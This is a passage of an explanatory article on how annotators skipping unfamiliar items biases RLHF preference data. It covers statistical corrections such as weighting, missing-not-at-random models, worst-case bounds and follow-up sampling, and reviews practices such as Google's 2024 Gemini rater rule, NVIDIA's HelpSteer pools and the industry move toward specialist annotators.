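The formula has a target built into it, which is the result that the full pool would give if everyone rated everything. A developer with a different target should use different weights:

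weight = how much of this kind of rating the developer wants / how much of it arrived

To restore coverage of neglected subjects, ratings should be weighted by prompt, without changing the mix of annotators. In the pool of 100 annotators described earlier, random assignment with skipping gave cardiology items 0.64 ratings each. If everyday items average 2.7 ratings, each cardiology rating would need a weight of about 4.2. But only 8% of those ratings came from the two cardiologists, so the weights would mostly amplify guesses. With routing, cardiology items got 1.8 ratings each, all from cardiologists, and a weight of 1.5 would be enough. Weighting by prompt therefore works best after routing has directed items to annotators who know the subject.

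Weighting annotators is still appropriate when the aim is to represent a population's opinions, as with the panel in which half of one group skipped. In that case, someone who responds often is no more likely to be right than anyone else.

Platforms can also choose weights to make the combined answer as accurate as possible. *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option* (Li, Vempaty and Varshney, 2016) does this for workers who may skip small tasks they can't do, such as transcribing sounds that their own language doesn't distinguish. Some workers are "greedy" and answer whether or not they are able to. The algorithm estimates how many there are and, depending on the estimate, either ignores the problem or tries to remove them. In simulations, it beat conventional majority voting.

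### Voluntary feedback from users

Reward models trained on clicks, copies and upvotes need more correction than those trained on paid ratings, because so few users respond. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses two problems with such feedback. Some of it is wrong, for example when a user presses the wrong button, and users respond mostly to answers they feel strongly about.

For the first problem, they adjust the loss so that training on faulty labels should give the same result as training on clean ones. The basic arithmetic of such corrections is simple. If a share a of likes enters the log as dislikes, a share b of dislikes enters as likes, and the true share of likes is p, then:

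recorded share = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

p = (recorded share − b) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 20% and b = 10%, a recorded share of 52% implies a true share of 60%. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024), which combines error rates with doubly robust estimation, requires the two estimated rates to sum to less than 1. If they summed to 1, liked and disliked responses would produce the same feedback, so the log would contain no information about preferences.

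For the second problem, CausalRM weights each example by the inverse of the probability that a user gives feedback on that response. In experiments with several language models and datasets, models trained with its rewards performed better, with gains of 49.2% on the WildGuardMix safety test and 32.7% on HarmBench.

Weighting by a propensity that depends only on the response can correct for goodbyes attracting more reactions than refusals, but not for differences between users who see the same response. If users who dislike an answer react more readily than those who like it, both groups get the same weight and the shift in log-odds remains.

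Weighting may also fail if silence counts as dislike. Wang and colleagues, a team that overlaps with CausalRM's, compared several corrections in the simulation of silent users described earlier. The table shows how much of the variation in true labels each reward model explained:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence treated as dislike | 12% | 15% | 55% |
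| The same, with inverse propensity weights | 6% | 15% | 59% |
| The same, with doubly robust estimation | 10% | 23% | 50% |
| The same, with a stabilised doubly robust method | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| Reasons for silence modelled | 31% | 52% | 79% |

Plain weighting worsened results on the first dataset and barely changed them on the second. A satisfied user who leaves no rating is still labeled dissatisfied, and weighting doesn't correct that label.

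The method in the last row estimates, for each response, the chance y that a user likes it and the chance t that a user is inclined to react. If a response gets no reaction, the probability that the user liked it anyway is y(1 − t)/(1 − yt). With y = 60% and t = 10%, this is 57%, so the missing reaction counts as 0.57 of a like in training.

Feedback alone can't separate y from t, because the number of reactions depends only on their product. A response with y = 60% and t = 10% gets as many reactions as one with y = 10% and t = 60%. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but the proof doesn't show how a developer would know that they are. Paid annotation avoids this difficulty because a skip button records each skip explicitly.

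### Modelling skips and preferences together

A statistical model can include the dependence of skipping on the unseen rating. Dittrich, Francis and colleagues (2012), in *Missing observations in paired comparison data*, combine the Bradley–Terry model of preferences with a second model of which comparisons are missing. Hatzinger and Dittrich (2011), in *prefmod*, a presentation of software for such models, give one version of the second part:

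P(skip, given preference y) = σ(α + βy)

Here y is +1 for someone who would choose the first response and −1 for someone who would choose the second. The number α sets the general level of skipping, and β sets how much it depends on the preference. If β is 0, the missing answers resemble the observed ones. For a skipped comparison, the model adds up the probabilities of both possible answers:

P(skip) = p × σ(α + β) + (1 − p) × σ(α − β)

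One comparison can't determine α, β and p. Suppose 100 people produce 40 ratings for A, 20 for B and 40 skips. A model with β = 0 and p = 67% fits these counts exactly, and so does one with β = −0.90, α = −0.49 and p = 50%.

The rest of the model's information comes from assuming that preferences are consistent across comparisons. Suppose A beats B by a true log-odds of 0.5 and B beats C by 0.5, so A should beat C by 1.0. Suppose also that annotators always see the responses in alphabetical order, and that selective skipping adds 0.3 in favour of the response shown first. The observed log-odds are then 0.8 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and 1.3 for A over C. The first two add up to 1.6, which exceeds the third by 0.3, the effect of skipping.

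But a habit of choosing the first response would produce the same three numbers. Differences in skip rates between the pairs could help tell the two explanations apart only if α is the same for every pair. A test based on the model for whether ratings are missing not at random therefore works only if the model's other assumptions are right.

Dittrich and colleagues applied their model to a survey that compared five qualities of teachers and found little evidence that skipping depended on the answers people would have given. But annotators may have different reasons to skip a technical question.

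The approach also needs several comparisons of the same responses, but many preference datasets compare only two responses per prompt. Its full table of possibilities grows quickly with the number of responses. Five responses make ten pairs, which allow 1,024 patterns of answers and 1,024 of skips, or about a million combinations.

A developer can also use such a model just to check how much the results depend on the assumption about skipping. Hatzinger and Dittrich fitted versions with and without β to data from 98 students who compared four hostile statements about immigration. If the two versions rank a set of responses differently, the existing ratings are not enough to decide which ranking is right.

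### Worst-case bounds

A developer can also make no assumption about the missing ratings and calculate the range of possible results. Suppose 60% of annotators answer, and two thirds of those prefer A. People who answered and prefer A make up 40% of the whole group. If everyone who skipped would have chosen B, the true share for A is 40%. If they would all have chosen A, it is 80%. With a response rate r and an observed share q, the limits are:

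lowest share = r × q

highest share = r × q + (1 − r)

The width of the range equals the skip rate, 1 − r, so adding annotators with the same skip rate won't narrow it. The reward difference lies between −0.41 and 1.39, so the data don't show which response people prefer. With two thirds of the ratings in favour of A, A's majority would be certain only if more than 75% of people answered. These limits leave out sampling error, which widens the range further.

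A weaker assumption than "missing at random" can narrow the range. If neither side is more than twice as likely to answer as the other, the true share for A is between 50% and 80%, so A is at least as popular as B. The developer still has to justify the factor of two based on what is known about why people skip.

The bounds are on the share of all raters who would give a particular answer if everyone had to rate the item. If most raters who skip the item have no preference, that share may not be what the developer wants to know.

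### Following up a random sample of skips

New ratings can narrow the range without assumptions about why people skipped items. The developer sends a random sample of the skipped items to annotators who can judge them. Because the sample is random, the developer knows the exact probability of a follow-up, even if the original skips depended on the unseen ratings.

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses a similar idea to evaluate language models. Usage logs are biased because the same traits can affect which model people choose and how they judge its answers. The paper combines a large log with a small experiment that overrides people's choice of model.

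In a hypothetical project, annotators receive 10,000 items and skip 2,000 of them. The developer wants to know how often the longer response is better. It wins 62% of the 8,000 rated items, so the worst-case range for all 10,000 runs from 49.6%, if it loses every skipped item, to 69.6%, if it wins every one.

The developer sends 200 of the skipped items, chosen at random, to specialists who charge $15 each. The longer response wins 45% of those, which gives an overall estimate of 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 45% = 58.6%. The size of the follow-up affects the cost and the margin of error:

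| Skipped items followed up | Cost | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $750 | ±2.9 points |
| 200 | $3,000 | ±1.6 points |
| 800 | $12,000 | ±1.1 points |
| All 2,000 | $30,000 | ±1.0 points |

The first 200 follow-ups provide most of the benefit. Spending the same $3,000 on 3,000 more ordinary items would leave the worst-case range 20 points wide.

For training, each of the 200 follow-up ratings gets a weight of 10 because it represents ten skipped items. This weighting reduces the effective sample size of the 8,200 ratings to about 3,570, so a developer might prefer to follow up on more items and use smaller weights.

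A simple random sample may miss rare subjects. If 100 of the 2,000 skipped items concern cardiology, a sample of 200 will contain about ten of them. The developer could instead follow up 40 cardiology items, give each a weight of 2.5, and sample the remaining subjects separately.

Specialists may also skip some items. If they decline 20 of the 200 items, the unresolved share falls from 20% of all items to about 2%, and the worst-case range shrinks from 20 points to 2, before accounting for sampling error. The follow-up form should include a tie option and a way to report a faulty prompt, so that specialists don't skip these cases too.

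The estimate above also mixes two kinds of annotator. The longer response may do worse on skipped items because those items differ, or because specialists prefer shorter answers. To tell which, the developer can have the specialists rate 100 randomly chosen items that the first annotators rated, for another $1,500. If the specialists prefer the longer response on 52% of these items, compared with 62% originally, about ten points of the 17-point gap come from the difference in annotators. The specialists' own estimate for all items would then be 0.8 × 52% + 0.2 × 45% = 50.6%. With a sample of 100, the 52% has a margin of error of about ten points, so this check would detect only large differences.

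Sending skipped items to other people can show which response is better, but not what the people who skipped them would have preferred. A developer who is measuring public opinion should instead go back to a random sample of the people who skipped and offer them clearer instructions, more time or higher pay.

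## Skip rules and specialist annotators in working pipelines

A developer can follow up on skipped items only if it lets annotators skip them. In December 2024, Google withdrew most of the permission to skip from contractors who rated its chatbot, Gemini.

### Google's new rule for Gemini raters

The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Google had told them to skip any prompt that needed "critical expertise" they didn't have, such as in coding or mathematics. The new guideline, which TechCrunch obtained, began, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the subject. According to Techzine, they could still skip only if the prompt or response was missing, or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms.

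In an internal message, one contractor objected that skipping was meant to improve accuracy by passing the prompt to someone better qualified. But the news reports don't establish whether GlobalLogic did this. If it didn't, the old rule allowing skips kept guesses out of the data but left specialist subjects with few ratings.

Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes a reply from Google spokesperson Shira McNamara, who said that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help Google measure how well its systems work. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google added that the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because contractors rate only what they understand. Google also pointed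 to FACTS Grounding, a new benchmark that checks whether a model's answers are accurate to the material it is given.

If ratings only measure Gemini's performance, the reward model errors calculated earlier don't apply to them directly. But measurements can still influence which version a company releases. Google describes such a process for its search engine, in which raters compare results from the current version with those from another. Suppose a new version of Gemini formats its medical answers better but gets more doses wrong. Generalists who rate the formatting would favour the new version. FACTS Grounding might not detect the dosing errors either, since a chatbot often answers a question about warfarin without any source document.

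In 2023, Bloomberg interviewed contractors who rated Bard, Google's predecessor to Gemini. According to the passage OSNews quotes, people without specific expertise assessed answers about medication doses and state laws, sometimes with only three minutes per answer. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that these contractors worked for Appen and Accenture, so GlobalLogic's old skip rule may never have applied to them.

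The reports on the new rule date from December 2024 and can't show whether it is still in force.

### Ratings with a warning attached

The new rule created a third option between skipping an item and giving an ordinary forced rating, in which the contractor rates the item but flags a lack of expertise. How useful a flagged rating is depends on what the developer does with the flag.

Suppose 30 cardiologists and 70 generalists compare the two answers to the warfarin question, and 90% of the cardiologists pick the safe one. The dangerous answer has neater formatting. Generalists who follow the instruction to rate what they understand judge the formatting, and 70% of them prefer the dangerous answer. If the developer trains a reward model on these comparisons, the results are:

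| What generalists do | What the developer does | Share for the safe answer | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | Counts every rating equally | 62% | 0.49 |
| Judge the formatting and flag | Ignores the flags | 48% | −0.08 |
| Judge the formatting and flag | Leaves out flagged ratings | 90% | 2.20 |

Ignoring the flags gives a worse result than random guessing, because the instruction biases the generalists' errors in one direction. Leaving out flagged ratings solves this problem but also discards the generalists' judgements of formatting. Splitting the item into separate scores, as described earlier, would let the developer keep those judgements.

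Flags have some advantages over skips. Developers can count flags by subject and send a sample of the flagged items to specialists. Annotators also complete the items they flag, so they don't lose pay as they might by skipping. In a survey of 160 US data workers, Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* found that 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. An annotator who earns $15 an hour but isn't paid for waiting loses $5 by skipping a 20-minute item when no other task is available.

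A free-text note is harder to use in training than a checkbox, and overconfident annotators won't write one. Contractors may also avoid flagging gaps in their knowledge if they fear that the record will lose them future work. The reports on Google don't show what the company does with the notes.

### What written protocols specify

The early RLHF projects, including OpenAI's InstructGPT, did little to match annotators with subjects they knew. In 2022, Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts and compared the responses, and Meta used a similar method for Llama 2.

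When annotators write their own prompts, they can abstain from unfamiliar subjects without leaving a record. A generalist who knows nothing about heart valves is unlikely to ask about them, so the annotator rarely needs a skip button and the dataset rarely covers the subject. Developers can fill such gaps by recruiting specialists, who will ask about their own fields.

NVIDIA has used more annotators with each generation of its HelpSteer datasets. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used about 1,000, all in the United States, compared with 200 for its predecessor. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions rated responses for HelpSteer3-Preference. *HelpSteer3* (2025), a related dataset of written feedback and edits, involved over 7,000 people, with separate pools for giving feedback and revising the responses.

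Large pools make it harder to measure each person's expertise. HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 items with three to five ratings each, or roughly 19 to 32 ratings per annotator. Even if all of these were gold questions, the margin of error for an annotator with 70% accuracy would be at least 16 percentage points. Vendors may know more about their annotators from other projects.

Wang and colleagues list 11 kinds of task that annotators must flag and leave unrated, three of which concern skills. For instance, annotators outside the Code pool must flag tasks that require them to write or understand non-trivial code. Because this rule depends on the pool rather than the annotator's judgement, overconfidence matters less, but a general annotator who can program still can't rate the item. The guidelines don't specify whether flagged items then go to the Code pool.

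The guidelines also require annotators who consider two responses equally good to mark the shorter one as slightly better. If all three annotators see a tie, they vote unanimously for the shorter response, so the item passes the filters and enters training. The filters remove items on which the annotators see small differences and split two to one. The reward model therefore learns to prefer shorter responses from items on which the annotators had no preference.

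Matching annotators to items by skill can change other features of the pool. About 57% of the annotators for general items were in the United States. For code items, 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. The pools also used the rating scale differently. Scale AI's annotators, who handled general, science and code items, most often called one response "better". Translated's annotators, who handled multilingual items, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Neither pool rated the other's prompts, so the ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

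Some protocols deliberately avoid expert matching, which isn't needed when annotators report personal preferences. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India rated responses according to their own opinions, and many of the conversations concerned their values.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a dashboard that OpenAI contractors use to rate real ChatGPT conversations. Contractors choose a task before they see the user's prompt. They then read the prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and rate and critique a set of responses. The summary could help a reviewer notice when a contractor has misunderstood a technical question.

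When contractors choose tasks from a menu, assignment and abstention happen in the same step. If they avoid tasks that look difficult, the platform can't count those as skips unless it records which tasks each person saw and passed over. Without that record, it can't separate the assignment probability from the response probability.

The main rules compare as follows:

| Project | Annotators | Matching by subject | When annotators decline | What happens to the item |
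|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 contractors | Not reported | The task is very unclear | Not reported |
| Gemini, old rule | GlobalLogic contractors | Not reported | They lack critical expertise | Not reported |
| Gemini, new rule | GlobalLogic contractors | Not reported | Text is missing, or harmful content requires consent | Not reported |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Over 6,400 people | Pools for general items, science, code and languages | The task fits one of 11 flags | It gets no rating |
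| Project Lily, 2026 | Hundreds of contractors | Contractors choose their tasks | The task raises safety concerns or contains personal information | The contractor escalates it |

### The move towards specialists

In 2025, developers increasingly looked for annotators with professional knowledge. Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, directly or through vendors, even though they had the strongest language models. That September, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 members of its annotation team. The company was cutting back on general "AI tutors" and planned to have ten times as many specialist tutors.

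Recruitment firms supply many specialist annotators. OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, some of whom work for Mercor, a company that hires experts to train AI models (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). Another supplier, Scale AI, lost business after Meta invested $14.3 billion in it. Fortune reported in June 2025 that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale and that Google planned to cut ties too. When a developer changes suppliers, it may lose the records that show which annotators are good at what.

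Hiring professionals doesn't guarantee that they will rate material from their profession. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes how Outlier, a platform for AI training work, recruited journalists. But in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, one journalist who checks AI-generated videos for visual errors reports using no journalism skills. A developer that counts this person as an expert has recruited a specialist without assigning them work that uses their expertise.

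Some research projects match annotators to subjects much more closely. *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written literature surveys, had 30 experts who held or were completing PhDs compare surveys only from their own disciplines. They could choose "no preference", which was recorded as a tie. The plan was to compare every pair of 11 systems in both orders, which takes 110 comparisons per discipline. Each expert made 50, so biology, physics and psychology, which had one expert each, got less than half of the planned comparisons. The experts' total workload was only about 14 hours, so recruiting a second biologist may have been harder than paying for the time.

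Specialists also need instructions. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that developers often leave the criteria for a good response unspecified, especially when the annotators are experts, and expect the reward model to learn them from the ratings. Even experts can take lazy shortcuts when they judge citations. A cardiologist who knows that a medical claim is correct may not check whether the cited study supports it. The paper recommends clear criteria for citations and tools that help annotators find the relevant passages.

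### Grading criteria written by experts

Experts can also write criteria for judging responses instead of comparing responses. OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 grading criteria from 262 physicians. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and an AI model decides whether a response meets it.

A physician might write these criteria for the warfarin question:

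- Warns against switching to the newer drug: +10
- Tells the patient to speak to a doctor before changing treatment: +4
- Approves the switch: −10

A response that only warns against the switch earns 10 of the 14 available points. One that approves the switch but recommends seeing a doctor gets −6, regardless of its formatting. The physician writes the criteria once, and the developer can use them to score thousands of responses. If used in training, such criteria would provide a reward without requiring an expert to compare every pair of responses.

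This method handles gaps in knowledge earlier, because a physician who doesn't know about heart valves can decline to write criteria before anyone has rated a response. But a list of criteria may leave out errors its writer didn't foresee. A response that recommends the right drug at ten times the usual dose would still get full marks under the criteria above for warning against the switch. The AI grader can also misread the response or a criterion.

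*ProfBench* (2025) applies the method to several professions. The researchers first tested candidates on their subject and their understanding of the work. The 38 participants averaged more than five years' experience after their highest degree. They wrote 80 tasks of the sort they might give a junior colleague, set and weighted the grading criteria, and then assessed responses. Reviewers with experience in the same field had to approve each stage. A limit of five tasks per person prevented one expert's interests from dominating, but it restricted how much a rare specialist could contribute.

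Both projects tested models, so they don't show that expert criteria produce a better reward model than expert comparisons. Unlike pairwise ratings, the criteria let a developer see why a response lost points.

### Pay, AI use and careless ratings

Published pay rates for general work are low. Bloomberg found Bard contractors earning as little as $14 an hour, and the median in the Communications Workers of America survey was $15. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, paid its 599 annotators £10 an hour. Scale AI bases pay partly on specialist skills and local living costs, but Wang and colleagues give no amounts for HelpSteer3-Preference, so outsiders can't calculate how much more its specialist pools cost.

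In a small survey that a union helped run, 87% of workers reported regularly getting tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those given a time estimate for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work. Inadequate training may mean poor instructions as well as an unfamiliar subject, but the figures still suggest that the situation of Google's contractors isn't unusual.

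An annotator who faces an unfamiliar subject may ask a chatbot. Cox reports that contractors have lost their jobs on OpenAI projects for using AI, and Mercor prohibits using language models to complete its projects. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, unusual punctuation and very fast work. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software because it is unreliable.

These bans protect the independence of human ratings, but they leave generalists who may not skip with fewer options. Secretly copying a chatbot's verdict also distorts estimates of an annotator's expertise, because the rating may look like a knowledgeable person's. *PrivacyAlign* allows AI help openly. Annotators first submit their own labels, preference and explanation, then see an AI-written comparison of the two responses and may revise their answers. A project that keeps both versions can check how far people follow the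 AI.

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and sometimes chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. Neither a skip button nor a professional qualification would stop sabotage. One interview can't show how common this is, but it is a reason to keep gold questions in specialist pools too.

### Opting out of disturbing material

Google's new rule still lets annotators skip harmful content that requires a consent form. This exception has a different purpose from the one Google removed, since an annotator may be able to judge a response about self-harm and still have a good reason not to read it. In the union's survey, only 23% of workers had health insurance from their employer, so many would have little help if the material affected them.

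Opting out of distressing subjects can change a safety dataset, just as skipping reversed the panel's vote in an earlier example. If the people who opt out are also more likely to call a response harmful, their absence makes the response look safer. Developers should therefore record these opt-outs separately from skips for lack of knowledge, because a specialist can supply missing knowledge but may not share the views of the people who left.

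Removing unsafe material altogether protects every annotator. Wang and colleagues filtered out unsafe prompts and responses and told annotators to flag any that remained, regardless of the user's intention. The rule covers a novelist's question about how a character could build a bomb, and a fictional conversation between a psychologist and a patient who self-harms. A reward model trained only on this dataset would get few examples of good answers to either request, so the developer needs other data to teach the model when to refuse and how to help safely.

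*PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, kept difficult prompts but restricted who rated them. Controversial, toxic and adversarial prompts went only to staff of NASK, a Polish research institute, who had extra training in ethics and safety. Outside annotators received only neutral prompts. The project had chosen them from 70 applicants, partly by their agreement with expert labels.

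This arrangement preserves coverage of unsafe requests without exposing outside workers to them, but one institution's staff supply all the ratings on controversial subjects. If they share a political outlook or an unusually strict view of harm, there are no ratings from another group to reveal it. A developer could reduce this risk by training willing people from several backgrounds and letting them leave the work at any time.

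### What developers don't publish

Leading developers publish little about how they select annotators for commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) examined Meta's account of Llama 2 and found that it described tests of annotators' reading, writing and understanding of the guidelines, but not the number of annotators or their demographics. It was also unclear whether the people who compared responses had taken those tests. Meta's later publications did not fill these gaps. Coyne finds that technical reports often explain annotation choices only partly or not at all.

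Much of the public information comes from leaked documents and anonymous workers, who may risk their jobs by talking. The contractors Cox interviewed were not authorised to speak to the press. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on a labour complaint involving GlobalLogic. A team leader among Google's AI "super-raters" said the company had introduced a policy on workers' "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and working conditions.

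Laboratories do not publish skip rates by subject, which would be the most useful figure for judging the problems in this area. Outsiders could use these rates to calculate the width of the worst-case range described earlier for each subject. The rates would need to separate skips for lack of knowledge from skips due to faulty prompts or opt-outs.

Outsiders also can't see how many skipped items later reach a specialist, how often specialists decline them, or whether a flag reduces a rating's weight in training. Developers don't report what share of their medical or legal ratings comes from people qualified in those fields. They could release all these figures as totals without revealing prompts or annotators' identities.
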